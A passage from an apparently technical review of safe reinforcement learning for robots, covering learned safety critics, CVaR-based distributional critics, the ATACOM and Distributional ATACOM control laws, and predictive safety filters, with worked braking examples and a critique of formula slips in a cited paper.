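In the last row of the table, the robot starts at 0.95 m and crosses the line, but the discounted H is negative, which wrongly marks the start as safe. At a starting speed of 2 m/s, discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers H by about 15 cm, so every start between 0.85 m and 1.0 m is misclassified this way. With γ = 0.999, the error shrinks to 1.7 cm. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy of raising γ toward 1 during training, but this also weakens the property that makes training converge. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted formulations change what reachability means, and proposes one that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place.

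V and F keep the boundary in the right place however strong the discounting, but both are tiny when a violation is far off. A violation 10 seconds ahead gives F = 0.0066, which a neural network can't distinguish from zero. Günster and colleagues' network also never outputs zero, because its last layer computes log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The designer therefore has to choose a threshold below which a state counts as safe. With a threshold of 0.05 on F, even a violation that is certain to happen goes unnoticed until it is 298 steps, or about six seconds, away.

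A value of 0.05 can also mean a 5% chance of a violation right now. *Recovery RL* (2020) avoids this ambiguity by ending every episode at the first violation. Without discounting, its critic's value is then the probability of a future violation, but it no longer shows whether the violation is near.

Eisele and colleagues convert their safety value into a lower bound on the expected time to failure. They give the robot one point per safe step and a large penalty at failure, which makes the value a rescaled version of F. The bound is equivalent to log F / log γ steps, or 69 steps for F = 0.5. It is correct but can be falsely comforting, because F is also 0.5 if half of all runs fail immediately and the other half never fail.

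### The value belongs to one policy

All of these values describe what happens if the robot keeps following a particular policy, so they show whether a state is feasible under that policy, not whether it is viable. For the gently braking policy described earlier, V is positive at 1.5 m even though that state is viable. A designer who took the positive value to mean that failure is unavoidable would wrongly rule the state out.

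The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A robot that brakes fully at once from 1.1 m stops 10 cm short of the line, so V is 0. Suppose training changes the policy so that it waits a tenth of a second before braking. The robot then travels another 20 cm and stops 10 cm past the line, but the network still returns 0 until it has been trained on the new policy.

In Günster and colleagues' simulated air hockey task, the learned value was inaccurate in the corners of the table because the policy did not perform well there. Elsewhere on the table, the region that the network classed as safe shrank to a small patch early in training and then grew as the policy improved.

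Feasible policy iteration, which Yang, Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a procedure based on this dependence. Each round first computes the set of states from which the current policy is safe. Inside that set, the method improves the reward but permits only actions that keep the robot inside. Outside it, the method changes the policy to reduce the safety value. Yang and colleagues prove that the set never shrinks from one round to the next and converges to the largest possible one. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and exact values, so the guarantee does not carry over when the method uses neural networks. In their experiments, the method had no violations on low-dimensional tasks and fewer than existing methods on larger ones.

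### Failures that disappear from the data

A safety critic has to learn from failures, but a policy produces fewer of them as it improves. Many algorithms train on a replay buffer, a store of recent steps in which new steps replace the oldest. Günster and colleagues trained for a million steps with a buffer that held 200,000, so a failure would be dropped 200,000 steps after it was recorded. Once the buffer held no failures, the network would train only on safe steps, and its values near the boundary could drift down until the policy failed there again. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists this kind of forgetting among the reasons learned values can't guarantee safety within a limited number of training steps.

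Günster and colleagues keep unsafe steps in a separate, smaller failure buffer and draw part of every training batch from it. This preserves the violations but not the steps leading up to them, where a warning is useful, so those steps must still come from the main buffer. *Recovery RL* instead starts with a set of recorded violations, which someone has to collect in advance.

Even when the data contains enough failures, the value function is slow to learn to predict them from earlier states. A one-step update passes information from a state only to the one before it. In the braking example, information about the violation has to pass back through 28 states, and the target at each one depends on a value estimate that may be wrong.

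Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters on a Unitree G1 humanoid that they pushed off balance or threw balls at. They kept the walking policy fixed and trained only the critic. Their method draws a random number of steps, about 100 on average before truncation, and uses the worst k over those steps as part of the target. They compared it with the one-step method of Fisac and colleagues and measured how much of the available warning time each critic used before a violation.

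| | One-step updates | Multi-step updates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, balance on flat ground | 22% | nearly 100% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 23% | 99% |
| Real robot, balance on flat ground | 62% | 81% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 14% | 74% |

Discounting was not the main cause of the late warnings. A one-step version without the (1 − γ)k(s) term reached only 26% on flat ground in simulation. The difference may partly reflect learning speed, since training lasted only 2,000 gradient steps. On the real robot, the multi-step critic still classed as safe 31% of the states that led to a violation in the ball task. It would therefore be useful for early warning but unreliable as the only safeguard.

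### Learning the spread of future costs

When the system is random, V is an average, so a limit on V has the same weakness as the limits on expected cost described earlier. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a policy meets the limit on average but exceeds it in 81% of runs.

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic uses a *distributional safety critic*, which learns the spread of the future cost as well as its mean. One network predicts the mean μ and another the variance Σ. The method then assumes the cost follows a normal distribution and uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to keep the CVaR, rather than the mean, within the limit.

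For a normal distribution, both the quantile and the CVaR have simple formulas. Let σ = √Σ be the standard deviation, α the level, z the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α, and φ the standard normal density. Then

quantile = μ + σz,

CVaR = μ + σφ(z)/(1 − α).

Suppose μ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.9. Then z = 1.28 and φ(z)/(1 − α) = 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. The quantile is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.84, so the cost exceeds 0.84 in one run out of ten. The CVaR is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.755 = 1.08, which is the average cost of those worst runs. If the limit is 0.5, the mean is well below it but the CVaR exceeds it.

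The normal distribution fits poorly here because it gives a 34% chance of a negative cost, which is impossible. Suppose the cost is actually 1.45 with a probability of 13.8% and zero otherwise. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before, but all of the worst 10% of runs cost 1.45, so the true CVaR is 1.45 instead of 1.08. Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge in a longer version of their work, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), that the normal approximation can underestimate the cost. They add a variant that learns the quantiles directly and find that it behaves more cautiously. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also learns quantiles. Günster and colleagues tried both the normal and quantile versions on a simulated navigation task and found the normal version slightly better, though they had tuned the settings for it.

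Constraining the tail seems to reduce violations, whichever version a designer uses. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and another CVaR method both had fewer violations than methods that constrain the expected cost.

### Deriving the variance

The variance network needs a recursive target too. Let Z(s) be the random total of discounted violations from state s, and let k′ = max(k(s), 0) be the violation now. Then Z(s) = k′ + γZ(s′). Squaring both sides and taking the average gives

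E[Z(s)²] = k′² + 2γk′E[μ(s′)] + γ²E[Σ(s′) + μ(s′)²],

because the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean. Subtracting μ(s)² leaves the variance:

Σ(s) = k′² + 2γk′E[μ(s′)] + γ²E[Σ(s′) + μ(s′)²] − μ(s)².

The cross term, 2γk′E[μ(s′)], contains the next state's mean. Yang, Simão and colleagues print the formula this way in 2021 and refer to Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, for the proof. Substituting μ(s) = k′ + γE[μ(s′)] simplifies it to

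Σ(s) = γ²(E[Σ(s′)] + Var[μ(s′)]).

The current violation k′ has dropped out, as it should, because a known cost adds no uncertainty.

Günster and colleagues print the next state's variance in the cross term instead of its mean. If the robot has stopped 0.2 m past the line and stays there, its total is 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 m with no randomness, so the variance should be zero. The correct formula gives 0.04 + 7.92 + 392.04 − 400 = 0. The printed version omits the 7.92, so the variance comes out negative. The error arises only in states that already violate the constraint, because elsewhere k′ is zero and the cross term vanishes. But the recursion computes each state's variance from the next state's, so the error also spreads back to the safe states that lead to a violation.

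The paper's CVaR formula has a similar slip that affects every state. It multiplies φ(z)/(1 − α) by the variance, Σ, when it should use the standard deviation. In the example above, this gives 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.755 = 0.64, which is too low because the average of the worst 10% of runs can't be below 0.84, the point where the worst 10% begin. For standard deviations above 1, the slip makes the estimate too high.

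*Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, contains the same two formulas. Its training loss takes the square root of Σ, which confirms that Σ is a variance. The experiments depend on the code, which may be correct. If it is not, the method's self-adjusting CVaR threshold could partly compensate for the wrong scale, but not separately for each state.

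### Whether the spread includes ignorance

In the simplified formula for Σ(s), variance enters only when the same state leads to next states with different expected costs, which reflects randomness in the system or the policy. It therefore doesn't follow that the distributional view captures epistemic uncertainty, although Günster and colleagues write that it lets them estimate the "total uncertainty of the model", which would include it. Yang, Simão and colleagues, whose approach the method builds on, say in 2022 that their cost distribution comes from aleatoric uncertainty and the policy.

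Suppose a robot has only driven at up to 2 m/s and has always stopped in time. Every recorded cost is zero, so the targets for both the mean and the variance are zero. There are no data at 4 m/s, so nothing in training raises either output at that speed. The network may well return a CVaR close to zero there, although it could return a high one by chance.

The spread can reflect ignorance in one case, when a simulator gives each simulated robot a different brake strength and so turns uncertainty about the real brake into variation in the data. Günster and colleagues recommend such randomization for transfer to real robots, but it covers only the unknowns that the designer thought to vary. The recursion can also understate the effect of these unknowns, because it joins steps from different robots as if the brake strength changed along the way, much like the rollouts that redraw the network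 at every step.

A more direct approach is to train several critics and count their disagreement as additional variance. If each critic predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, and their means average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. With a normal distribution, the CVaR rises from 1.08 to 1.44. The critics must estimate cost, however. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses an ensemble for the reward, which helps exploration but adds nothing to the estimate of future cost.

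*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small rally car to drive off-road at high speed. It combined a risk-sensitive objective with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so that the policy avoided situations unlike those in its data. The car crashed less often during training, but it also started with restricted actions and gained more freedom as it learned, so the reduction can't be attributed to the risk estimate alone.

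Two works from 2026 include uncertainty in the definition of failure. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) computes the constraint decay function, F, from the smallest number of steps to a violation that an uncertain model allows. If the robot is 1.2 m from the line and moving at 2 m/s, its brake strength might be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². At the middle value of 2 m/s², it stops in time and F is 0. With the weakest brake, it crosses the line at step 46, so the cautious value of F is 0.99⁴⁶, or 0.63. If a few test stops ruled out a brake weaker than 1.7 m/s², the cautious value would return to 0.

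Eisele and colleagues define their safety value so that leaving the learned model's certain set counts as a failure, just as a crash does. Their critic can therefore give a safe state a low value only because the robot has no data there. As the robot collects more data, the certain set grows and these false alarms become rarer. However, as noted earlier, the ensemble's networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

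## Restricting actions with a learned long-term constraint

Distributional ATACOM, which Günster and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, limits a robot's actions using a learned safety value function, which can predict a violation many steps ahead. Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, this limit applies to every action, including during training. The method extends ATACOM (short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), in which a designer must specify the limit in advance.

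### From an inequality to a surface

Suppose a robot drives toward a person and must not cross a line drawn around that person. The robot is at distance d from the line, and its action a is its speed toward the line. For now, assume a new speed takes effect immediately. As with the wall, k = −d and the requirement is k ≤ 0.

ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ, which can't be negative, and replaces the inequality with an equation:

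k + μ = 0.

In the example μ = d, so the slack is the room the robot has left. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) calls this surface the constraint manifold. Every point on it is safe, because μ is never negative and so k is never positive. ATACOM keeps the robot on the surface by allowing only motion tangent to it. Robohub compares this to a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is tangent.

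The surface ends where the slack reaches zero, so the slack also needs a rule that stops it there. ATACOM uses

μ̇ = α(μ)u_μ,

where μ̇ is the rate of change of the slack, u_μ is an artificial command, and α is a function that is zero at μ = 0 and grows with μ. The closer the slack gets to zero, the more slowly it can change, and Liu and colleagues prove that it never gets there in finite time. Since the distance equals the slack, the robot has to slow down as well.

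### The control law on one constraint

ATACOM assumes that the robot's dynamics have the form ṡ = f(s) + G(s)a, so the action's effect is proportional to the action. The constraint function then changes at the rate ψ + J_G a. The *drift* ψ is how fast k would change if the robot did nothing, and J_G is the effect of one unit of action. To stay on the surface, the robot needs

ψ + J_G a + α(μ)u_μ = 0.

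ATACOM's control law solves this equation and leaves the rest of the motion to the policy:

(a, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu.

Here u is the policy's output, J is the row (J_G, α(μ)), and c = k + μ is the distance from the surface. J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which gives the smallest command that produces a required effect. B contains the tangent directions, so JB = 0. In the example, J_G = 1.

**The tangent term, Bu,** applies the policy's action u as far as the surface allows. For one constraint, B = (α, −1)/√(1 + α²), so the robot's speed is uα/√(1 + α²). This speed is close to u far from the line, where α is large, and falls to zero at the line, where α is zero. If the robot can also move sideways, that motion is unchanged, so the robot can slide along the line.

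**The drift term, −J⁺ψ,** responds to changes the robot didn't cause. If the person walks toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, ψ is 0.5 and the term adds a retreat of 0.5/(1 + α²) m/s. The table uses α = e^(4μ) − 1, with μ in meters, and a policy that always outputs 1 m/s toward the person.

| Distance to the line | Tangent term | Drift term | Executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 m/s |
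| 0.5 m | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.77 | −0.20 | 0.57 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.44 | −0.40 | 0.04 m/s |
| 0 m | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 m/s |

If the person stands still, only the tangent term remains. If the person walks away, ψ is negative, and the drift term would make the robot follow. Liu and colleagues therefore set negative drift to zero.

The correction term, −λJ⁺c, is zero while the robot is on the safe side. The term is necessary because a real controller holds each command for a short time, during which the robot moves in a straight line and can leave a curved surface. If λ is 10 per second and the robot is 2 cm over the line, c is 0.02 m and the robot backs off at 0.2 m/s. With the same λ, a steady, unmodeled push of 0.1 m/s toward the person could hold the robot at most 1 cm over the line, where the correction cancels the push. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this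 bound for limited disturbances.

The designer still has to choose how steeply α rises. Liu and colleagues trained a point robot to drive around a fixed obstacle with several versions of α, using 25 random seeds for each. The robot never hit the obstacle, but with the gentlest version it moved too cautiously to reach the target in time. A steeper α changes the policy's actions less but requires more frequent control updates.

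### What a designer has to supply

ATACOM needs a model of the robot's own dynamics and a differentiable constraint function. It doesn't need a model of how people move, only an estimate of their current speed. The quality of that estimate made a large difference in one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, where a robot had to cross an area with ten obstacles that could move as fast as it could. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of 1,000 episodes when given their exact speeds, 64% when the speeds were estimated from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

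Some collisions happened even with exact speeds, because obstacles closed in from several sides until no action could satisfy every constraint, as with the cornered prey described earlier. Liu and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

A constraint can also be wrong for the way a robot is controlled. Many robots command acceleration, which changes the speed now and the distance only later. For the constraint k = −d, J_G is then zero, so ATACOM can't use the action to keep the robot away from the line. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to constrain position and speed together. In its simplest form this is

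v ≤ κd,

where v is the robot's speed and κ is a constant that the designer picks. Consider the robot from the first section, which drives at 2 m/s toward a wall 0.8 m away and can brake at 2 m/s². With κ = 2.5 per second it satisfies the new constraint exactly, yet it can no longer stop. Staying within v ≤ κd can require braking at κv, which here is 5 m/s². With κ = 1 the brakes are strong enough, but the robot must then be 2 m from the wall at that speed, twice its actual stopping distance. Liu and colleagues describe the design of constraints that respect the limits of the motors as an open problem.

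ATACOM can work on real hardware when it has a good constraint. Liu and colleagues used it to train a seven-joint KUKA arm to shoot air hockey pucks into a goal under 21 constraints on its joints and its position over the table. The policy scored on 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 practice shots on the real robot over about 24 hours, it scored on 71%, compared with 30% for an existing planner. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

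### Replacing the hand-written constraint

Distributional ATACOM keeps the control law but puts a learned function in place of k(s):

F(s) = CVaR(s) − δ.

CVaR(s) is the safety critic's risk-weighted prediction of future violations from state s, and δ is a threshold. Differentiating the critic network gives the gradient needed for J_G. The learned constraint also deals with the acceleration problem. At 0.8 m from the wall, a robot moving at 2 m/s will crash, but one moving at 1 m/s can stop within 0.25 m. A well-trained critic gives different values for the two speeds, so braking lowers F right away.

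At each step of training, the program does the following:

1. It computes F(s) and its gradient from the current safety critic.
2. It draws a command u from the policy and converts it into an action a = W(s, u), where W stands for the control law.
3. It executes a and stores the step in the replay buffer. If the state violates the original constraint, a copy goes into a separate failure buffer.
4. It draws a batch of old steps from both buffers and updates the safety critic, the estimate of future reward and the policy.

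Each record in the failure buffer consists of a state, the size of the violation and the next state, which is all the safety critic needs. The buffer keeps violations available after they have become rare, as described in the previous section. But the records come from earlier policies, so if those policies were slow to get back to safety, the critic will be too pessimistic about a newer policy that recovers quickly.

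### A threshold that follows the budget

With δ = 0, no state would count as safe, because the network's output is always positive. Günster and colleagues therefore tried several fixed thresholds on the air hockey task. High thresholds allowed more violations. Low thresholds slowed learning. They also delayed safe behavior, because a robot that hardly explores gives the safety critic little data to learn from.

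Their solution is to adjust δ after every episode. The designer sets a budget C̄ for the discounted total of violations. For each state in the episode, the program computes the total D that actually followed, and then moves δ so that

CVaR(s) − δ comes closer to D − C̄.

The learned constraint should thus be positive where the robot exceeded its budget and negative where it stayed within it. Suppose the budget is 1 and the critic predicted 3. If the actual total was 2, the robot exceeded the budget by 1, and the best δ for this state is 2. If the actual total was 0.5, the best δ is 3.5. Because all states share one threshold, δ settles at a compromise between their best values, and it should end up near the budget once the predictions are accurate. Early in training, δ tended to be high, which encouraged exploration. It later fell to a value that reflected the budget.

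The threshold δ also limits the slack, μ = δ − CVaR(s), which can't exceed δ because CVaR can't be negative. In the hand-written version, the slack can grow to several meters. If δ shrinks toward zero, so does α, and the control law then suppresses motion wherever the critic's output has a noticeable slope.

### Training on the executed action

The control law changes as the safety critic learns. A policy output u of 1 m/s might produce 0.4 m/s early in training and 0.9 m/s later in the same state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a second network, the reward critic, estimates how much reward will follow from an action. If it were trained on u, old records would distort its estimates, because the same u produced a different velocity when they were recorded.

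Günster and colleagues train the reward critic on the executed action a instead. The effect of a on the robot doesn't depend on the learned constraint, so old records stay valid. To improve the policy, they backpropagate from the predicted reward through the action and the policy output to the network's parameters. The derivative of the action with respect to the policy output is easy to compute because W is an explicit formula. It is harder to compute for the many safety filters that solve an optimization problem at every step.

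The reward critic's target still shifts a little when the constraint changes. The underlying algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random, and the randomness of the executed actions depends on the constraint. Günster and colleagues argue that the effect is negligible because the bonus is small.

### Three simulated tasks

Günster and colleagues compare Distributional ATACOM with unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic and four constrained methods. Two of these, Lagrangian Soft Actor-Critic and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, build on Soft Actor-Critic. The other two are RCPO, which is also a Lagrangian method, and a Lagrangian version of PPO. They tuned the settings with 10 random seeds and ran the chosen settings with 25.

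In the *cart-pole* task, a cart must move the tip of a pole to a target at the other end of a rail without letting the pole tilt more than 90 degrees. In the *navigation* task, a wheeled TIAGo robot drives to a goal while a Fetch robot moves between random targets without reacting to the TIAGo. The Fetch also swings its arm in a figure eight. The TIAGo's policy receives the position of the Fetch's hand but not its joint angles, so the rest of the arm is partly unpredictable. In the *air hockey* task, a planar arm with three joints, controlled by acceleration, shoots a puck at a goal without touching the table's edges or exceeding its joint limits.

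| Task | Budget, Distributional ATACOM | Budget, other constrained methods | Task performance | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 40 | 5 | fastest learning among the constrained methods, though RCPO ended higher | small, but not zero |
| Navigation | 0 | 0 | best | fewest |
| Air hockey | 1 | 0 | slower learning, lower final reward than the two constrained Soft Actor-Critic methods | fewest |

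The navigation result is the most convincing. Distributional ATACOM was the only method that learned to actively avoid the other robot, and Günster mentions in the thesis that it even drove backward to do so. The other methods behaved much alike. Günster and colleagues suspect that the Lagrangian methods got stuck because the goal and the constraint pushed the robot in different directions. Distributional ATACOM also had information that the others lacked, because its control law includes a model of the TIAGo and uses the Fetch's speed in the drift term. The comparison therefore shows the value of this prior knowledge as well as of the learned constraint.

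The cart-pole comparison is harder to interpret because the methods used different budgets. The violation in that task never exceeds 1 per step, so a budget of 40 would allow at least 40 steps with the pole hanging straight down. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and the Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic could also have used 40, but a budget of 5 gave them a better balance of safety and performance. The other two methods were only run with 5. Violations are measured on the same scale for all methods, so the outcomes are comparable, but the table doesn't show which method would do best under the same budget.

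In air hockey, Distributional ATACOM lost reward mainly when the puck started near the edge of the table. When Günster and colleagues removed those starting positions, its reward rose more than that of the two Soft Actor-Critic baselines. The baselines' violations fell more than its own did. They had learned to hit these pucks by going over the edge.

The tuned settings also made little use of the distribution of future violations. For cart-pole and air hockey, the chosen "accepted risk" was 0.9, which corresponds to α = 0.1 in the CVaR. (This α is a probability level, unrelated to the function α(μ).) The CVaR is then the average of the worst 90% of outcomes, which for a normal distribution is only 0.2 standard deviations above the ordinary average. For navigation, the accepted risk was 0.5, which raises this to 0.8 standard deviations. In a separate navigation test with a fixed threshold,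 a lower accepted risk made the robot safer, but with the adaptive threshold, the accepted risk mattered mostly early in training because δ later compensated for it.

### Hand-designed constraints and learned models

For air hockey, a good constraint can be written by hand and used as a reference. Günster and colleagues ran the original ATACOM with a forward-invariant constraint and with one that wasn't forward-invariant. Distributional ATACOM performed close to the forward-invariant version and kept violations low. ATACOM with the other constraint had about the same reward and violations as unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic. Restricting every action therefore helps little if the restriction permits states from which the robot can't recover.

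One of three further baselines, SafeLayerTD3, had the same weakness. It learns to predict the constraint by supervised learning and uses the prediction to correct actions. It earned about as much reward as Distributional ATACOM but struggled to stay safe, which Günster and colleagues attribute to a constraint that doesn't account for long-term safety. The second baseline, which learns a control barrier function together with the policy, became reasonably safe, but more slowly and with more violations than Distributional ATACOM. The third, SafeLOOP, looks ahead with a learned dynamics model. It was safe but barely moved the arm, and it takes so much computation that it ran for only 500,000 steps, half as many as Distributional ATACOM.

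### Wrong models and impossible budgets

The control law needs a dynamics model, and errors in that model can lead to violations. Liu and colleagues tested this with the original ATACOM on the simulated seven-joint arm by giving it an incorrect maximum joint speed. With the correct value, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation. Values that were too low generally led to fewer violations than values that were too high, because an arm that is slower than its model can't carry out the commands meant to keep it safe.

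Günster and colleagues added friction-like damping and random disturbances to the three-joint arm and left both out of the model. As they added more, the robot earned less reward, but safety stayed about the same. The safety critic had learned from the disturbed arm, so the learned constraint partly made up for the incorrect model. The disturbances were present throughout training, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a joint started to wear after training ended.

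A budget that the robot can't meet causes a different problem, because it can stop the robot from attempting its task. In cart-pole, a pole that falls usually stays down, so one failure uses up a large part of any budget. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, Distributional ATACOM learned to balance the pole at its starting point but never moved toward the target. According to Günster and colleagues, δ had shrunk toward zero, which made the policy extremely conservative. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic was much less sensitive to the budget. An impossible budget raises its penalty, but the penalty is only weighed against the reward and doesn't block any action.

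The better response depends on the task. It is better for a surgical robot to stop than to continue outside its limits, whereas a few light bumps may be acceptable for a robot that sorts parcels. But if the designer sets the budget too low, the robot does nothing, and the designer may have to try several budgets to find one that works.

### What the learned constraint still can't do

Distributional ATACOM's largest limitation is that its safety critic learns about unsafe states by visiting them, so the method reduces violations during training but needs some early on to learn from. Günster and colleagues say this makes training directly on real robots difficult, and they ran all their experiments in simulation. They expect a policy trained in a realistic simulator to transfer to a real robot without further training, but they didn't test this. They also suggest starting from recorded data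 to avoid many of the early violations.

Distributional ATACOM also failed on the harder version of its test task, air hockey with a seven-joint arm. Günster's thesis reports that the method overestimated the danger when it had to learn the constraints, and became too cautious to play. This is probably because a seven-joint arm has far more states to explore. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-joint arm on real hardware with the original ATACOM, but they wrote the constraints by hand, so their result is no evidence that the learned version would work on the same robot.

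One compromise would be to specify simple limits, such as the joint stops, by hand and learn only the rest. Günster and colleagues consider this easy to add but leave open how to resolve conflicts between the two kinds of constraint. The thesis adds that the critic received a cost signal that measured how far the robot had exceeded its limit. Many real robots would only get a signal that something had gone wrong.

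### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since worked on some of these problems. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie et al., 2025) scales the policy's actions to respect constraints and reports up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods on tasks with sparse costs. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies the original ATACOM control law to the output of large pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It covers critical parts of the robot with imaginary spheres and places constraints, again written by hand, on the spheres' distance from obstacles.

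*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2024 work and shares three authors with it. It fixes a flaw that also appears in the example with the person. At 0.1 m from the line, the tangent term reduces a 1 m/s output toward the person to 0.44 m/s, but it reduces a 1 m/s output away from the person by just as much. A robot close to a limit therefore has trouble leaving it. The new version checks the direction first and ignores every constraint from which the action would move the robot away. In the example, the robot would retreat at the full 1 m/s. If the model and the constraints are correct, this doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because it changes only safe actions.

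With hand-written constraints, the change sped up learning on all the simulated tasks, with 15 seeds each. These included air hockey with the seven-joint arm, which unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic didn't learn to play. Violations stayed close to zero overall but could be higher in the first stage of training, when the robot had more freedom. The benefit was less consistent for Distributional ATACOM. On the three-joint arm, the change sped up learning with about the same level of safety when the policy controlled joint speeds, but had no clear effect when the policy controlled accelerations.

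Magliano and colleagues also tried leaving out the long-term prediction. Under speed control the arm can stop at once, so a constraint on the current state is enough. They trained a network to predict that constraint directly, and at first this gave similar performance with more violations. They then fixed the threshold and removed the warm-up phase, in which the robot moves without the learned limit. This version learned faster and more safely than all the others. Predicting future violations thus slows training and reduces accuracy, and a designer can leave it out when the robot has negligible momentum. Robots that command acceleration still need the prediction, but nobody has yet shown on hardware that the learned constraint works for them.

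## Filtering each action with an uncertain dynamics model

Distributional ATACOM's safety critic needs examples of failures before it can predict them. A learned dynamics model can generate these examples in simulation, where failures cause no damage. A *safety filter* can also use such a model to check each action *a* that the policy proposes, just before the robot executes it. If *a* could lead to failure, the filter replaces it with the closest acceptable action *u*, the one that minimizes ‖*a* − *u*‖². Otherwise, the robot executes *a*.

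A check on each action ensures long-term safety if it keeps the robot inside a forward-invariant set of safe states. Filters differ mainly in how they establish that the robot will stay in such a set and how they account for model errors.

### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* h(s) describes the set with a single number, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, the filter accepts an action only if the next state s′ satisfies

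h(s′) ≥ (1 − q)h(s),

where q is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If the condition holds at every step, then after t steps h is still at least (1 − q)ᵗ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

For the robot that drives toward a wall, the stopping margin d − v²/2b is a barrier function. At 2 m/s, one step of coasting uses up 4 cm of margin. With q = 0.1, the filter lets the robot lose at most a tenth of its margin per step:

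| Margin | Largest loss allowed | What the filter does if the policy coasts at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5 cm | nothing |
| 0.25 m | 2.5 cm | brakes at 0.75 m/s² |
| 0.1 m | 1 cm | brakes at 1.5 m/s² |
| 0 m | 0 cm | brakes fully, at 2 m/s² |

With q = 1, the filter would accept coasting until the last 4 cm and then brake hard.

The condition is useful only if some available action can always satisfy it. The plain distance d fails this test. At 2 m/s and 0.39 m from the wall, q = 0.1 lets the distance shrink by 3.9 cm, but the robot covers 3.96 cm even under full braking, so no action satisfies the condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) notes that barrier functions become harder to find as the number of state variables grows.

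### Planning an escape at every step

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new plan at each step, so it doesn't need a formula for the whole set. The plan has N actions, the first as close as possible to the policy's action. It must keep every predicted state safe, respect the motors' limits, and end in a *terminal set*, a set of safe states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot executes the first action and measures its new state, and then the filter plans again.

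If the model is exact, one successful search guarantees that all later ones succeed. After the robot takes the first action, the remaining N − 1 actions of the old plan still lead safely to the terminal set. The filter can complete a new plan by adding one action from the known controller, which keeps the robot in the set. The filter may find a better plan, but this one is always available, and the same argument applies at the next step.

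In the wall example, the simplest terminal set is standing still, and the known controller keeps the brake on. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 50 steps, so with N = 50 the filter allows any approach at up to 2 m/s from which the robot can still stop. With N = 10, the robot can only stop from 0.4 m/s, so the filter would limit it to that speed even far from the wall. A larger terminal set removes this restriction. If the designer already knows the set v² ≤ 2bd, a one-step plan is enough.

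Without the terminal set, the argument fails. Suppose the filter only requires ten safe steps, and the robot coasts at 2 m/s until it is 0.37 m from the wall. The filter still accepts another step of coasting, because nine steps of full braking would then leave the robot 2 mm short of the wall. But the robot would still be moving at more than 1.6 m/s, and no eleventh action could prevent a collision. One step later, the robot is 0.33 m from the wall and ten steps of full braking would cover 0.36 m, so the filter finds no safe plan. Even if the robot brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. The cars that crashed in Yang and colleagues' braking simulation had the same problem.

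### A brake of uncertain strength

Now suppose the designer only knows that the brake can slow the robot by somewhere between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s². Under full braking from 2 m/s, the predicted position becomes a range that widens with time:

| Time | Distance covered, strong brake | Distance covered, weak brake | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.44 m | 0.45 m | 1 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 0.80 m | 5 cm |
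| 1 s | 1.00 m | 1.20 m | 20 cm |
| 1.25 s | 1.00 m | 1.25 m | 25 cm |

To be safe with every possible brake, the filter has to start full braking at 1.25 m instead of 1.0 m, and the plan has to cover 63 steps instead of 50. If the brake is strong, the robot stops 25 cm earlier than necessary. A filter that used the middle value, 1.8 m/s², would start braking at 1.11 m, and a robot with the weakest brake would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

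### How UPSi plans with a learned ensemble

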